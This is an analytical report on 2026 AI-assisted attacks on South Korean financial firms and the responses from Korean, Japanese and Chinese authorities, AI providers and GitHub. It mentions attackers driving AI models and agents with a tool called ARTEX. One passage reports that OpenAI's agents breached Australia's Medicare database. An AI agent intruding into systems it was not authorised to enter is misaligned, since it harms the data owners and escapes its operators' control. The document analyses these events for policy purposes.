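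Seoul Shinmun's *금융당국 “580개사 전수조사, 취약점 나오면 서비스 즉시 중단” 초강수* (2026) reported that if a check finds a serious flaw, the firm must suspend the service at once and may restart it only after a repair and with the chief executive's approval. Firms must also record what they checked and how they reached their conclusions. These rules give security staff an argument they may have lacked, because the sales department is less likely to overrule an engineer who wants to switch off a profitable loan service if the chief executive will have to answer for the decision.

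The threat of punishment can also encourage managers to hide flaws. The regulators tried to reduce that risk by promising to take into account honest efforts to find and fix problems. The FSS had made a similar offer on 9 September, three weeks before the first disclosure. It would consider lighter sanctions for minor incidents at firms that corrected their own faults, but would act sternly if a superficial check led to a major incident (Financial News, 2026). Firms were supposed to be making those corrections through November, so the attacks came during an exercise meant to fix missing patches and former employees' active accounts.

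The plans to protect customers included monitoring Telegram and the dark web for stolen data, and a law requiring financial firms to cover part of the losses from phone scams even when the firms are not at fault. The no-fault rule would matter because several companies may have leaked the same person's phone number and income, and a scammed customer can rarely prove which leak the caller used.

In its account of the 5 November announcement, The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) carried a report that the leaked data did not include names or national identification numbers. This is incorrect, because Shinhan had disclosed leaks of both. In Do's narrower and more plausible account, the authorities had not confirmed any leak that raised the risk of fraudulent payments. The stolen 1 billion won came from funds that the firms managed, and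 customers' own money was intact.

The November announcement set out inspections, warnings and planned legislation, but no fines for the autumn's breaches. A Fitch analyst had predicted in October that the breaches would lead to regulatory penalties and compensation costs. The chairman said the regulators would hold managers to account for serious failures and, after any future incident, would examine whether the firm had carried out this round of checks properly.

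### Should banks connect their internal networks to AI?

South Korean financial firms have to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. An intruder who gets into an employee's email computer through a malicious attachment should therefore be unable to reach the customer database. But banks usually access the most capable AI models over the internet, and those models run on another company's computers. This means a bank's security staff can't simply give such a model their internal source code or logs and ask it to look for flaws.

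The regulators were easing the network separation rule long before the breaches, having published a plan for reform in August 2024. Alarm over Mythos then led to a special exemption for security work, described in the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). A selected firm receives a no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to penalise it for departing from the rule. The letter lasts one year and covers only AI models and online software used for security. In return, the firm must put other safeguards in place and report what it learns.

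| Date in 2026 | Step | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | First exemption for security work | 49 large firms eligible, about 10 places in the first round |
| 3 September | Second round announced | 75 eligible, 15 places |
| 26 October | FSS says a complete lifting is under review | Firms with strong AI security |
| 1 December | FSC announces a plan to lift the rule | Firms with advanced security, with wider exceptions for testing |

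The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) gives the details of the second round. If the FSC filled every place in both rounds, 25 firms received the exemption, about 4% of the number it set out to inspect in November.

The breaches at first seemed to slow the easing of network-separation rules. On 6 October, Park and Cho (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*, accused the authorities of zigzagging, because the chairman had called two days earlier for using AI to defend against AI. By 8 October the chairman was again arguing for easing in parliament. Later that month, Newsway's *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"* (2026) reported that the FSS was considering fully lifting the rules for financial firms with AI security capabilities.

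The case for easing is mainly about speed. If an attacker's agent can test a bank's websites all night, the bank will want to find the same flaws first. In the first trial, advanced models examined millions of lines of source code within hours and found weaknesses equally consistently regardless of the staff's skill, according to Do's *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다* (2026). These results are promising, but they come from the authority promoting the policy. The article doesn't give the number of serious flaws found, the number missed or the share of false alarms, which a bank would want to know before relying on such a model.

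Park Min-gyu, a ruling-party lawmaker, also argued at the parliamentary hearing that banks collect too many access records for people to read, and that an AI system could look for odd behaviour in them as it happens. Do's *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"* (2026) reports Park's complaint that the rule already allowed exceptions for some cloud services but not for AI used in security. The special exemption hadn't solved this, because only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied. Park blamed the one-year limit, since a firm might build an expensive system and then have to switch it off.

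The case against starts from the fact that every outside connection is another possible way in for attackers. A 5 November column by Lee Eun-seo (2026), *금융권 AI 보안망, 당국에 기대서만은 안 된다*, made this point and warned that small and medium-sized firms were short of specialists and money. Savings banks, which include Yegaram, average only about six security staff, according to Park Min-gyu.

Attackers targeted ConnectWise, whose backup product had standing access to customers' systems. A security tool that can read a bank's source code and logs from outside could become the same kind of target. A thief who stole the tool's credentials might obtain a list of the bank's unfixed flaws, even without reaching any customer data.

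The autumn's breaches are weaker evidence for either side than they first appear. At Shinhan, the intruder took data from a service that had to be reachable from outside because loan solicitors used it. Network separation could not have prevented that, but it may have kept the intruder away from more important systems. Investigators would have to establish whether the intruder tried to reach those systems and, if so, what stopped them. Many of the failings the regulators found, such as missing patches, could also be detected without an advanced model.

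If banks stop separating their networks, they will need another safeguard. Lee Do-hoon (2026) reported in *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권* that speakers at a conference on 12 November recommended zero trust. Under this approach, users are not trusted just because they are inside the bank's network, and the system keeps checking what each user may do. If a clerk who normally opens 30 customer files a day suddenly requests 3,000, the system can block the account. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argued that separation alone does little to contain an intruder who is already inside. The point is reasonable, though Illumio sells products for containing such intruders. A consultant from PwC advised banks to plan the change over three or five years.

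Do's *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다* (2026) reports that the FSC's plan of 1 December was to pursue an exemption from the rule for firms with advanced security. A joint task force with industry, due to start work that month, would settle the details, so the rule was still in place in early December. Starting with the best-defended firms is sensible, but it does the least for those with six security staff. In November, the FSC had promised smaller firms a shared AI service that would continually look for weaknesses and suggest repairs. This could give them much of the benefit without each having to run its own system.

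The same plan would let financial firms share some customer data with affiliates and partners, and would loosen the requirement for individual consent in advance. This is surprising two months after the leaks, because more copies of the data give thieves more places to steal it from. In November the chairman had complained about firms that were breached after another company in the same group had been.

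### Japan's response before and after GMO's report

Toshiharu Furukawa, Japan's digital transformation minister, called ministries and agencies together on 8 October, and the National Cybersecurity Office planned to issue warnings to businesses. On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, spoke of a "national cyberspace emergency", according to Sim and Teo. A week later the internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, responded to the intrusion at Arcadia by telling local governments to have more than one way of sending disaster alerts. That advice is sound whether or not the intruder used AI.

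These statements show that the government took the breaches seriously, but they all came before 19 October, so they can't confirm that GMO found ARTEX on an attack server or that one group was behind several of the leaks. The police may have checked the finding without announcing the result.

The later Japanese-led inquiry found tools such as ARTEX on most of its suspected attack servers. JPCERT/CC, which was tracking many of those servers, is an incorporated association, not a ministry, but it has no security products to sell. The inquiry's findings and JPCERT/CC's work make GMO's account of ARTEX on an attack server more believable, though they don't confirm the details.

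Japan also has a law for more forceful action, known as active cyber defence, which parliament passed in 2025. *能動的サイバー防御の実装に向けた残された論点* (Sasaki, 2025) describes its three parts as cooperation with companies, analysis of communications data, and entering an attacker's server to disable it. Stan reported that GMO asked the government for active cyber defence after the extortion attack on its own group in late October. The request doesn't show that the government used these powers against the servers GMO had found.

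GMO left open whether the same people ran the seven servers in its report, and the answer would matter if the government considered disabling them. A government witness told parliament in 2025 that ministers would discuss such action campaign by campaign, and another described a campaign as a set of attacks that a particular group plans for a particular purpose. If unrelated criminals ran the servers, ministers would have several campaigns to consider.

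Sasaki also points out that disabling servers damages only the attacker's infrastructure and works best if the authorities have found all of it. A group that spent months building its own malware and network may need a long time to recover, but someone running ARTEX can rent another server and install a free copy. Public warnings that help victims block the attackers' point of entry could therefore do more lasting good.

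### What China's foreign ministry said

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, a Reuters journalist asked China's foreign ministry about the Korean case. Spokesperson Mao Ning said they did not know the specifics. Mao added that China opposes hacking and combats it under the law, and that it opposes spreading false information for political purposes even more. Mao also called for more international cooperation and new rules on AI and cybersecurity. Wallstreetcn's *美公司指控中国个人和机构用AI工具攻击韩国金融机构，外交部回应* (2026) carried the answer from the Chinese news site The Paper.

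Mao neither confirmed nor specifically denied CrowdStrike's findings, and didn't dispute any of the evidence, such as the prompts in Chinese or the résumé. The remark about false information suggests that the ministry considered the accusation politically motivated.

The Chinese reports also overstated the accusation. CrowdStrike had described a financially motivated attacker, not an institution. Wallstreetcn wrote that the company had accused a Chinese individual and "relevant institutions", and China News Service's *美公司指控中国机构用AI攻击韩国金融机构 外交部回应* (2026) mentions only Chinese institutions in its headline. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that an American company had blamed Chinese organisations without good evidence, much as some foreign readers concluded that China had attacked the banks.

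Mao's answer came before GMO's report and before Microsoft and CrowdStrike described espionage groups using ARTEX, so it doesn't cover those cases. The tool's developer closed the project the same day but cited misuse, and the timing is not evidence that the government ordered the closure.

### Cooperation between countries

The South Korean police said on 9 October that they were working with other countries to block attack servers abroad, but the statement Seo quotes doesn't name the countries. Blocking a server protects potential victims but, like publishing its address, can tip off the operator.

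Chinese help could be especially valuable in the Korean case because authorities in Guangdong could check much faster than Korean police working from outside China whether the university and town in the résumé match a real person. A negative result could also clear someone whose details the operator had borrowed. Mao called for cooperation in general terms but did not offer to make this check.

The United States contributed mainly by publishing information, such as the FBI's alert of 13 November. Public warnings are easier to arrange than a joint investigation because no government has to hand over evidence or accept another's view of who was responsible.

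### What the AI companies and GitHub could do

Lee Hyo-jin's article of 8 October lists the AI products that CrowdStrike found in the Korean case, but doesn't report a response from any of their makers. Each company would have seen a different part of the attacker's activity.

DeepSeek supplied the main model, probably through a reseller. Banning the reseller's account would cut off all its other customers, and the operator could switch to another reseller. DeepSeek could instead require resellers to identify their customers and pass on reports of abuse. Zhipu and xAI, the maker of Grok, may have been able to find the operator's accounts by searching for prompts that CrowdStrike had recovered, unless the operator also used a reseller for their models.

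Anthropic may have had no record of what the operator asked in the Claude Code sessions that ran on GLM or Grok, and banning a Claude account would not necessarily have stopped those sessions.

In a separate case, according to Smalley, Australian officials said in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked the country's Medicare database. An OpenAI executive apologised to Australia's parliament on 6 October, and the company changed its procedures so that it would quickly notify any organisation its agents had breached. OpenAI could promise this because the agents were its own, whereas DeepSeek would first have to recognise an attack in its reseller's traffic and then work out which bank the attacker had entered.

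Google and Anthropic had both warned that AI-assisted attacks were becoming more common worldwide, The Straits Times reported. In September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said one could assume that all attackers were using AI in some way. These general warnings don't confirm that ARTEX was used in Korea or Japan.

The developer, not GitHub, decided to withdraw the original code from the site on 8 October. GitHub could remove public forks that still carry the ARTEX name. That would make the tool harder for casual users to find, but it would also take it away from honest testers. It would not affect copies on other sites or on attackers' own machines.
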